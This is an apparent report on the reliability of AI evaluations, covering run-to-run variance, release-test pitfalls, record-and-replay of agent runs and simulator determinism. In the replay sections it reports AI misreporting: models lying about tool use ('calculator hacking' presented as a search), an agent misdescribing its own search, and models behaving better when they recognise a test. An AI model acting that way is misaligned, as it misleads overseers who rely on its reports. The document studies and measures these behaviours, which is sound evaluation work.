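The strict score cannot be calculated from the average alone. If every answer had the same independent 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right in only 70% of families. Its real score is much higher because its errors are concentrated on a few questions, so most families contain no errors. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The other half came from questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and only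 this half would look different on a rerun.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

The largest measurement of this variation in agents comes from Bjarnason and colleagues. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores for each combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported any of the ten scores.

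Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs repeatable. At that setting, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% with one agent program, and single runs ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. With the other agent program, two of the model's runs on the same task were identical for 93 tokens, until the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in only one file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

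The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by more than two points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a real improvement of two points, and 36 to detect an improvement of one point.

As in Verma's tests, the average can stay steady while individual results flip. In an early example, *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one agent that each scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, although the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across the six.

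A single run can be a fair guide to an average over hundreds of tasks but a poor guide to any one scenario that must pass. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variation in scores to differences between repeated runs, which at first seems to contradict Bjarnason and colleagues. But the total variation also includes large differences between benchmarks, questions and systems, and the 1% reflects only whether one whole run was better or worse than another. If one question changed from right to wrong while another changed from wrong to right, the run's score would stay the same, and those changes would count towards the quarter of the variation that *ReasonBENCH* could not explain.

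### The same failures or different ones each time

Two agents can both have a 60% success rate when one always passes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of passing each task. A single run gives both about the same score, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. If an agent passes a share p of its runs on a task, its score on that task is

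(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, and the one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on this research, explains that a developer can safeguard a deployment against a known set of failures, but not against failures that can occur on different tasks each time.

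Consistency is one of four dimensions in the framework, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The others are robustness (whether the agent copes with tool errors, changed data formats and reworded instructions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are). Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

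The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks were 26 customer service cases from τ-bench with verified answers and 165 general assistant tasks. Outcome consistency remained low even in the newer models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer service cases, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

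Five runs per task is a small number for measuring consistency. A task that an agent really passes half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five results cannot split evenly. The measured consistency is therefore somewhat too high for unstable tasks, which strengthens the finding that consistency was low.

A model that is always right is also consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. On the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the best of the newest models have come close. GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 94.2% and 87.8%. These results are for single answers without tools, whereas an agent takes many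 more steps at which two runs can diverge.

### What more runs average out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as NIST AI 800-3. The paper distinguishes two things that a test score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test might have included.

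The distinction matters because repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for the variance of an average score over n questions with k runs each:

(μ − μ² − σ²) / nk + σ² / n

Here μ is the average chance of a correct answer and σ² measures how much that chance differs between questions. The first term comes from a model's inconsistency on the same question, and it shrinks as k grows. The second comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it.

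Suppose a test has 200 scenarios, the candidate's average pass rate is 90%, and σ² is 0.05. The score then has the following standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Runs per scenario | For these 200 scenarios | For all similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

After ten runs, the shop has a precise measurement of how the agent does on its own 200 scenarios. Its estimate of how the agent will do with customers is much less precise, and another 90 runs would hardly improve it. If nobody can repeat the test, the shop has only what the first row shows.

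Keller and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with each AI model's ability. This method needs more assumptions than a simple average, but in many cases it gives narrower margins of error. It also separates the variation between questions from the variation within them. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, gives an example in which a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. In the first set, which asked about a small table of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. In the second, which asked whether an argument was valid, scores varied less from question to question, but the answers to each question were less consistent. A rerun would therefore change more individual results in the second set, although the average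 scores are the same.

If each question has been run only once, a tester cannot tell from the results alone whether a wrong answer means that the model always fails that question or that it was unlucky. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". A developer with a single unrepeatable result therefore has no estimate of how much that result might have varied.

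*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that repeating a test does not average out the effects of choices that stay the same in every run, such as the temperature and the scoring method.

### How a release test can give false assurance

The simplest way for a flawed system to pass is by luck. An agent that overpays on 30% of refunds passes a single test 70% of the time. A system can also pass a large test by luck if its failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the rate is one in 100, the chance falls to 0.5%. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones.

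Rerunning only the failed scenarios can let a candidate pass by luck. Suppose a candidate passes each of 200 scenarios 90% of the time and must average 95% to meet the criterion. If the team reruns only the failures and counts a second-attempt pass, the expected score rises to 99%. If the team reruns every scenario and averages the results, the expected score stays at 90%. Choosing the best of several whole test runs also inflates the score. The Qwen3-32B agent averaged 22.3% over ten runs, but publishing only its best run would have meant reporting 25.2%.

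Deciding when to stop can have the same effect as choosing what to rerun. If the tester keeps going, an agent with a 5% failure rate will eventually pass 59 times in a row, after about 390 runs on average. The upper bound is valid only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* stresses, or uses a method designed for early stopping. A reviewer can expose a selected result by running the test again, but if the test can't be repeated, the reviewer depends on a complete list of attempts.

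Developers can also raise a score by dropping scenarios, even unintentionally. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions would not run on its machines. OpenAI stated that counting those tasks as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, OpenAI also used 477 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models.

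The omission probably mattered less than the worst case implies. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and it calculates that the same omission would change one model's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The page also reports that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Anthropic's later releases used all 500. Because OpenAI disclosed its number, readers could work out the limits.

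Dropping a scenario is more dangerous when the reason is that its results are unstable. Teams often treat flaky tests, which both pass and fail on an unchanged system, as a nuisance and set them aside. If the refund test fails only on days when the euro is expensive, a team that doesn't know the cause could label it flaky and remove the only test that detects overpayment.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a crash can be mistaken for a model's inability to do the task. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found requests rejected by rate limits, answers that came back empty or cut off, and answers that ran past a ten-minute limit. In that experiment, Epoch counted a question as failed if errors persisted after up to three retries. For its published scores, it normally resolves the errors first.

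A model that can carry out an attack in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. If a faulty tool ruins half of the attempts, the chance falls to 41%, and if the tool is down throughout, the chance is zero for any model. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a model already known to have the skill, run through the same procedure. If that model fails too, the test was broken, and the candidate's failure is not evidence that it lacks the skill. The control has to run under the same conditions, so a tester can't add it later if the test can't be repeated.

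Finally, a team may declare a fault repaired because it did not come back. If the refund agent overpays in 5% of runs and an engineer makes a change that has no effect, there is a 60% chance that ten reruns will all pass. For a failure that happens in 1% of runs, the chance is 90%. The engineer needs 59 clean runs to rule out the old 5% rate with 95% confidence. If she can restore conditions in which the old version failed every time, a single pass shows that the change made a difference in that case.

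### The case for evidence that nobody can repeat

Developers would lose valuable evidence if they used only repeatable tests. A fixed scenario tests for a failure that somebody has already imagined. People who improvise, or who use a system in a real setting, can find others. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that adds red-teaming and field tests to ordinary model tests for this reason. Przybocki of NIST says that red-teaming and field tests can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". With GPT-4o's flattering update, a few expert testers sensed a problem that the automated tests did not measure.

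A skilled attack that fails can also be stronger evidence of safety than a long list of fixed prompts. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. A failed attack is then nine times as likely if the model is safe (90%) as if it is unsafe (10%). Kaur calculates that matching this single session would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the question were whether a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000.

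The argument depends on the 90% and 10% in this example, which are invented. A team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often learns nothing about safety from a failed attempt. To measure a team's skill, a developer has to test the team on models with known faults, which few developers report doing. The session also counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. An unrepeatable session that finds nothing can therefore be good evidence of safety, but only if other, repeated tests have measured the team's skill.

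When a tester does find a failure, the result stands regardless of the tester's skill or the number of earlier attempts. If a tester persuades the refund agent to pay $112 on a $110 charge, and the ledger shows the payment, then the agent can overpay.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

No number of correct refunds can prove that the agent never refunds more than the customer paid. Correct refunds only lower the upper bound on the failure rate as they accumulate under the same conditions, and they cannot accumulate if the test cannot be repeated. A single overpayment disproves the claim, and the record of that one run is enough to show it, so a failure loses much less of its value as evidence when the test cannot be repeated.

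A failure that cannot be repeated is strong evidence against the candidate only if the record shows that the candidate was at fault. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of good runs will report about two false failures in 200, and an outage can produce many more. With a trace and a ledger entry, a reviewer can check whether the agent really sent $112. If the record contains only a "fail" verdict, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent, the grader or the currency service caused it.

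Even a well-documented failure shows only that a fault can occur, not how often it does. One failure in ten runs is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 44%, using the usual 95% interval. The shop would need more runs to tell whether the fault affects a few customers or nearly half of them.

Kaur's analysis appears to reverse the asymmetry. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time with one that does so 0.5% of the time, and finds that a clean result on 520 prompts can be 1.4 times as informative as a result with one harmful answer. The worse model would give about five harmful answers and the better one between two and three, so a result with only one harmful answer also favours the better model, though less strongly than a clean result does. For rarer harms, a single harmful answer counts against the model and carries more weight than a clean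 result. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer raises the odds that the model is the worse one by a factor of 1.5, and a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.3.

This question is about how often harm occurs, so passes and failures both matter. The asymmetry applies to whether harm can occur at all, so it is strongest for scenarios that a candidate must always pass. It is weaker for thresholds on an average, where one failure in 200 lowers the score by half a percentage point whether or not anyone can repeat it.

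In a test of dangerous capabilities, the model's success counts against release. If a documented run shows the model building a working attack, that proves it can do so, even if the test environment no longer exists. If the model fails once, its success rate could still be as high as 95%. In both kinds of test, a single clean run that nobody can repeat is never enough to approve a release, though a single documented bad run can be enough to hold one.

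## Recording an agent's run and replaying it

If the shop has a full trace from the Tuesday when a euro cost $1.12, it can replay its refund test at that rate for years. Programmers developed this method before language models existed, to investigate bugs that appeared once and that they couldn't reproduce.

### From debugging programs to testing agents

A computer processor nearly always produces the same result from the same inputs. The rr debugger, which programmers at Mozilla built to investigate bugs in the Firefox browser, relies on this. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr draws a boundary around a running program and records everything that crosses into it. The debugger then runs the program again and supplies the recorded inputs at the same points. If the recording is complete, the program repeats every step,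 including those that caused the bug.

The boundary lies between the program and the operating system. When the program reads a file, rr saves the bytes the operating system returns. During replay, rr gives the program those saved bytes instead of opening the file. Parts of a program that run simultaneously can interfere with each other unpredictably, so rr runs only one at a time and records when it switches between them. Programs like Firefox, which don't do much in parallel, take less than twice as long to run this way.

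rr could record a refund agent too, since a reply from the model is just another input that arrives over the network. But the recording would fit only the program that produced it. A repaired agent would read and write at different points, and the saved bytes would no longer match.

Programmers record larger steps when they want to test changed code. Web developers save a service's replies on "cassettes" and play them back in tests. *Good to Go* (2026) names this practice, alongside rr, as a forerunner of agent replay. Temporal, a system for running long business processes, keeps a history of completed steps so that a process can resume after a crash. According to Chawla and Koul, its users can also test changed code by running it against an old history.

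Some agent developers record runs to reuse successful behaviour. *Good to Go* turns one successful run into a fixed script and fills in current values each time, which saves model calls. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) also draws on successful runs and does not aim to repeat them exactly. A release test, by contrast, has to find out how a changed agent behaves in an old situation.

### What the recording has to contain

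In Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, the developer marks each model call, tool call and routing decision with one line of code. Each time the agent reaches a marked step, Chronicle saves an envelope with the input, the output and details such as the model version and temperature. For the refund on that Tuesday, the envelopes might hold the following.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Model, first call | Instructions, list of tools, customer's message | A request to look up the order |
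| Order lookup | Order number | Price €100, card charge $110 |
| Model, second call | Everything so far | A request for the exchange rate |
| Currency service | Euros to dollars | 1.12 |
| Model, third call | Everything so far | A request to refund $112 |
| Routing decision | Refund of $112 | No human approval needed |
| Refund function | Order number, $112 | Confirmation |

An envelope does not hold anything that a step reads while it runs. Suppose the shop's software checks the order date against the computer's clock to see whether the 30-day refund period has ended, and nobody marked that check for recording. A replay two months later will use the date of the replay, treat the order as too old and never reach the refund, even though every model and tool reply is in the record.

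A less obvious problem is that a recorded database reply can be wrong once an earlier step changes. Suppose the agent reads the ledger after the refund and the recorded reply is $112. If a repaired refund function blocks the payment during the replay, the reply will still be $112, and the agent may confirm a refund that never happened. Any step that depends on a changed step therefore has to run live too, with its database restored to the state it had during the recording.

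The record can also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's financial tests, the software logged a temperature of zero for the Claude models but sent the supplier no temperature, so the models ran at the supplier's default. Where the agent's decision changed between runs, the software also rewrote the logs and left the tool results empty. Those tool results therefore can't be replayed, although these were the cases most worth replaying.

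An agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for a recording. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request was for Ashburn. They wrap each tool in a small program that records every request and reply in a log the agent cannot change. A second program looks for calls that appear in the log or the agent's account but not both.

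### Turning an incident into a regression test

One of Chronicle's six incidents is the share sale described earlier, in which the tool mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares. The agent in this incident has three steps. A model requests the trade, a tool places it, and the model reports back. To turn the recording into a test, Chronicle does the following:

1. It serves the model's recorded request, so the tool receives exactly the input that caused the incident.
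2. It runs the current version of the trading tool on that request.
3. It runs the model's final step live, because the recorded report describes a sale that the repaired tool will have blocked.
4. It checks whether the tool blocked the order.

The developer stores the recording and the check with the program's code, and the test runs again after every change. The same method applies to another incident, in which the software took a refund amount from the order number. The repaired tool caps the amount.

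Chronicle also counts the calls. It labels each envelope with the step's name and the call's position, so the model's second call in a run is agent[2]. If the recorded agent asked for the exchange rate once and the new version asks twice, there is no envelope for the second request and the replay stops with an error. It also stops if the new version makes fewer calls than the record contains.

Some changes pass this check. An agent that looks up the original charge after issuing the refund makes the same number of calls as one that looks it up before, but only the second can use the charge to prevent an overpayment. Chawla and Koul suggest also recording the sequence of calls, but the version they tested does not. Chronicle also finds envelopes by name and position, not by the content of the request. A new agent that asked for details of the wrong order would therefore receive those of the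 right one, unless the test also compared the requests.

Recording each envelope takes about 23 microseconds. Replaying all six incidents takes less than 4 milliseconds and requires no payment to a model supplier.

The tests that ran the tool live missed 141 of the 192 changes to the repaired tools described earlier. Of the missed changes, 110 did not change the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. The other 31 altered details that the checks ignored on purpose, such as a status label, but the tool still blocked the action. Among changes that affected the recorded case, the tests caught 51 of 82, or 62%.

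The 110 undetectable changes point to a limit of any single recording. Suppose the shop's repaired refund function blocks payments above the original charge, and a programmer accidentally changes "above" to "at or above". Both versions block the recorded request for $112 on a $110 charge, so the test still passes, but the shop will now refuse every full refund.

The 20 identical replays used fixed programs in place of the models, so they are no evidence about replay with a live model. Each agent also has only three steps, without loops or retries. Chronicle cannot yet record parallel tool calls or repeat a recorded error, so it cannot replay incidents that began when a service timed out. *NovaFabric*, a newer recording tool, reproduces recorded errors from a model supplier, but its October 2026 report contains no new experiments.

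### When the candidate makes a call that is not in the record

Chronicle's incidents keep the model's request fixed and change the tool. A release test often needs the reverse, because the candidate contains a new model and the tools are part of the test conditions. *AgentAssay* (2026) lets testers reuse stored runs of the old version as a baseline. This halves the number of new runs, but testers still have to run the candidate. Vispute and Kadam propose running a new model or prompt on the tool results from past investigations, for example to compare two versions of a prompt on 200 old incidents. They have not yet published such a comparison.

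Replay is difficult when a new model calls different tools, or calls the same ones with different arguments. The old refund agent looked up the order by its number. If a new one searches by the customer's email address, the record contains no reply to that search. The tester must then stop the run, use a similar recorded reply, have a model write a reply, or call the real service.

By default, NovaFabric ends the replay with an error if the agent makes an unrecorded call or leaves a recorded reply unused. This prevents a false pass but does not show whether the candidate would have succeeded. A stopped run should therefore count as no result, because counting it as a failure would penalise any agent that works differently from the old one, even one that only skips an unnecessary lookup.

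When a replay stops at the first call that doesn't match the record, longer runs are less likely to finish. If each call has an independent 95% chance of matching, a run with 20 calls finishes only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The candidate behaves most like its predecessor in the runs that finish, so a pass rate based on those runs alone may not apply to the candidate's new behavior.

Approximate matching lets more runs finish, and it is harmless when two requests differ only in the order of their fields or in a plural ending. But a request for the exchange rate on 1 March looks very similar to one for 2 March. If the replay treats them as equivalent, an agent that asks for the wrong day receives the rate for the right day and passes. Names, dates, amounts and account numbers should therefore match exactly.

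The largest count of how often such cases arise comes from *Firefly*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They had a strong model explore 993 real tools, saved every reply, and used the saved replies in place of the live tools to train and test a small model. The small model made 124,765 tool calls in 16 test rounds.

| What the agent received | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The recorded reply to an identical call | 33.1% |
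| A recorded reply that a second model judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| A new reply written by the second model | 13.8% |
| An error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that 79% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. That figure excludes errors, and only a little over half of all calls received a real reply.

They acknowledge that an agent with a valid new approach may receive an error, but argue that this seldom matters. In failed runs, 67% of the calls differed greatly from the recorded ones, while in successful runs about 24% differed at all. The errors therefore seem to fall mostly on bad calls, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that an error can make a run fail. If a sensible call got an error and the run then failed, that call would add to the 67%. Separating the two explanations would require sending a sample of the rejected calls to the real tools.

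Calling real tools during a replay is the last option, and it brings back the problem that the recording was meant to solve. If the order comes from Tuesday's record and the exchange rate from Wednesday's live service, the run combines data that never existed together. A live call may also have consequences outside the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause during the test the harm that the test is meant to predict. NovaFabric sorts tools by whether they only read data or can change it, and requires the operator's permission before a tool that changes data runs live. It reports other network connections during a replay but does not block them.

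*CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle tool errors, uses a recorded reply if one exists, then tries the live service, and has a model write a reply if the service is unavailable. Two runs with the same calls can therefore get replies from different sources if a service was down during one of them. Testers who use this method should label each reply with its source so that reviewers can see which verdicts depend on replies written by a model.

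A simulated reply can also end up in the record. *StableToolBench* (2024), an early system of this kind, saves simulated replies in the same store as real ones. Later runs get the same reply, which makes scores steadier but also makes the simulator's mistakes permanent. When a call is missing from the record, *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, shows a model the eight most similar recorded calls and has it write a reply in the same format. It keeps these replies in a file separate from the main record. The researchers can later send the missing calls to the real services and add the real replies.

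### How well a model can stand in for a tool

Developers often have to simulate tools. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tests agents with 281 tools from a company's production catalogue, but a model writes all the tools' replies. Live tools were unsuitable because they limited the number of requests, often had no separate test environment, and could have changed real customers' data.

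*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately seven models could simulate a tool's replies. Each model received the stored data of a small software system, the code of one tool and a call to that tool, and had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

When a call changed no data, the models almost always correctly left the data alone. When a call did change data, the best model predicted the new data correctly 23% of the time and the worst 10%. The models' replies were often much more accurate than their data. For example, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right reply on 76% of the calls that changed data, but the right data on only 23%.

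This weakness is serious for the refund test because the grader reads the ledger. A model that simulates the refund function could reply that it has issued $108 and then record the wrong total, or nothing. The agent would see no sign of a problem, and the shop would reject a candidate that did everything right.

Models also applied rules that did not exist. Given a call to add three valid wildlife observations to a database, three models rejected them because of "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, and another called them duplicates submitted within a minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. In a release test, a rejection like this could make a good candidate fail or a bad one pass. For example, if the simulated refund function blocks the $112 payment because of a nonexistent rule, an agent that overpays will pass.

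The low scores overstate the problem somewhat. Liu and colleagues required every field to match, and some fields held the time from the computer's clock, which no model could have known. Models newer than the seven they tested may also do better. More reasoning is unlikely to be enough, since letting the same models reason first raised the best score to only about 25%.

It is more reliable to have a model write a program that imitates the tool than to have the model write each reply. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this using recordings of successful and failed calls. The program checks, for instance, that a calendar exists before adding an event. It keeps its own data and follows the same rules each time, and a person can read and correct those rules. But it can only imitate behaviour that appears in the recordings. If no recorded refund exceeded the original charge, the program may not respond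 to such a refund as the real tool would.

For tools it owns, such as the order lookup and the refund function, the shop can run the real code on a restored copy of the database instead of imitating the tools. The lookup then works whether the agent searches by email address or by order number. The shop needs recorded or simulated replies only for outside services, such as the currency service.

### Replaying past conversations before a release

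OpenAI now tests unreleased models by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. They take a conversation with an older model, keep everything up to and including one of the user's messages, and have the candidate model write the next reply. A grader then checks that reply for misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't need the user's response to what the new model said.

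The main study in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour typically differed from the later real ones by a factor of 1.5. When a type of misbehaviour became much more or less common with a new model, the replays predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

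Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, but almost all of those from traditional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to change its behaviour in a replay.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on recordings of its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the replay system. They concluded that this system caused most of the largest errors,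 and that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without its flaws.

Any tester can use this control. Before the shop replays its recordings with a new refund agent, it can replay them with the old one, several times to allow for chance. If the old agent often gets different verdicts than it did originally, or often makes calls that aren't in the recording, the replay is faulty and its verdict on the new agent is weak evidence.

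Agents that write software were a harder case, because one run can include hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 recorded runs of agents used by OpenAI employees and had a model simulate the tools' replies. They gave that model the original run, the program files as they were at the time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. A second model then had to tell the simulated run from the real one. The simulated run passed as the real one 11.6% of the time when the first model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

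This result does not establish that the simulated tools were accurate, because a convincing reply can still be wrong, as Liu and colleagues found. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.4, which misbehaved about as often when it replayed its own runs with simulated tools as it had with real ones. The program files probably helped a great deal, because they let the model playing the tools actually run many commands instead of guessing the output.

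### How a replay can pass for the wrong reason

A stub returns a fixed or recorded output in place of a live component. Full replay uses a stub for every step. In Chawla and Koul's tests, it marked even the repaired code as failing, because their recordings were of failures. Full replay of a successful run is more dangerous because every future candidate will pass. If the shop records a correct $108 refund and then serves every step from the record, a candidate that would refund $1,000 will pass too.

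The mistake is easy to miss when only some steps are stubs. Suppose the new agent runs live, but the grader's ledger query returns the recorded $108. None of the agent's decisions during the test can then affect the verdict. To check for this, the shop can break the agent on purpose, for instance by making it refund double the right amount. If the test still passes, the verdict does not depend on the agent's behavior.

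A recording can also go out of date without making the replay fail. If the currency service renames the field "rate" to "value", an agent that expects the old name will break in real use, but the replay will still pass because the recorded reply has the old name. The agent makes the same number of calls as before, so Chronicle's call count would not reveal the change.

The shop can detect this by occasionally sending the recorded request to the real service and comparing the structure of the new reply with that of the recorded one. The values will often differ, but that alone is no reason to replace the recording. The refund test detects overpayment only because its recorded rate is $1.12. If someone refreshed the recording on a day when the rate was $1.08, the agent that never checks the original charge would pass again. The shop should copy the new field name into the recording and keep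 the old rate.

The expected answer can also depend on the recorded reply. Lu and colleagues wrote their tasks from particular recorded results, including results from weather and stock-price tools, so their system gives priority to the replies each answer came from. If the tool returned a newer stock price, the expected answer would no longer be correct. Replay cannot test whether an agent works with current services, so a developer also needs a few live tests, and a release gate needs a rule for when a recording is too old to use.

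### Secrets and personal data in recordings

A trace of a refund may contain the customer's name, address and order history, as well as the password the shop's software uses to reach the payment service. Chronicle removes secrets before it saves an envelope. Removing them later is riskier, because developers store the recordings with the program's code, where earlier versions usually remain available.

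Recording software can itself leak sensitive data. An earlier version of NovaFabric copied all the settings of the computer that started a job into a description of the job on the computing cluster. Those settings can include passwords. The current version copies only settings on an approved list.

Removing personal data can change the test. If the recorder replaces every email address with the word "removed", two customers become indistinguishable, and a search by email address no longer matches its recorded reply. It is better to give each customer the same invented address throughout the recording, with a different address for each customer. Some tools avoid storing the data by keeping only a digest, a short code computed from the content. A digest can show that a reply has changed, but nobody can recover the reply from it, so NovaFabric cannot replay such a record.

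Keeping evidence can also conflict with a customer's right to have data deleted. NovaFabric deletes personal data by destroying the key needed to read it, but does not do this while a legal hold requires the company to preserve its records. The shop can avoid the conflict in most release scenarios by recording test orders from invented customers. It needs real customers' data only when it turns an incident into a test, and even then it can usually replace the names and keep the amounts.

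OpenAI's method requires real conversations. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying details. It left out business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so the method's predictions may not hold for those uses.

Privacy also prevents outside reviewers from repeating OpenAI's own test, because they cannot get the recordings. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. The misbehaviour rates predicted from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. An outside reviewer could therefore use public data to estimate roughly how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary chats.

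## Repeating driving scenarios in simulation

A company that wants to put driverless cars on the road has to show that its automated driving system is safe. Global rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 require the evidence to include credible tests, such as simulation, track tests and real-world driving (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*). Simulation lets a tester create dangerous situations cheaply and without risk. But popular simulators can give different results from identical inputs, even though the tester's control over the road, the weather and the other cars should make tests easy to repeat.

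### How a driving scenario is specified

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a typical scenario specification. It sets the road layout, weather, time of day, buildings and parked cars, and gives each moving vehicle a starting point, a destination and a target speed. The candidate drives one of these vehicles. At each time step, often a twentieth of a second, the simulator computes what the car's sensors would detect, the candidate responds with steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulator advances the scene by one step.

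The grader then computes a number from the recorded paths, such as the smallest distance between the candidate's car and any other vehicle. The candidate fails if that distance is zero or close to it. Other pass conditions require the car to stay in its lane or reach its destination in time.

Testers often look for the point at which a pass becomes a failure. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), the researchers chose distances between vehicles close to the critical values, where a small change decides whether the manoeuvre is safe. These scenarios reveal the most about a candidate, but small variations in the simulator can reverse their verdicts most easily. The researchers ran each case five times and counted the verdicts, because their simulator could produce different sensor data for the same situation.

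### Why identical inputs can give different results

Many driving simulators run on game engines, the software behind video games. CARLA, an open-source simulator that many researchers use, runs on Unreal Engine. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that players want smooth, fast graphics and don't need the same actions to have exactly the same outcome each time.

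**Time steps.** A game engine may keep the picture smooth by making each physics step as long as the previous frame took to draw, so the steps get longer when the computer is busy. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and a simple simulator moves it through each step at the speed it had when the step began. The car stops after 19.1 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and after 19.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. If a pedestrian is standing 19.3 metres ahead, the car hits them only with the longer steps. A fixed time step removes this source of variation.

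**Thread scheduling and processor load.** A game engine divides its work into threads that run in parallel, and the operating system decides when each one runs. The simulator may therefore add numbers or update vehicles in a different order from one run to the next. Other programs on the same computer can also delay a thread and change the timing of later steps.

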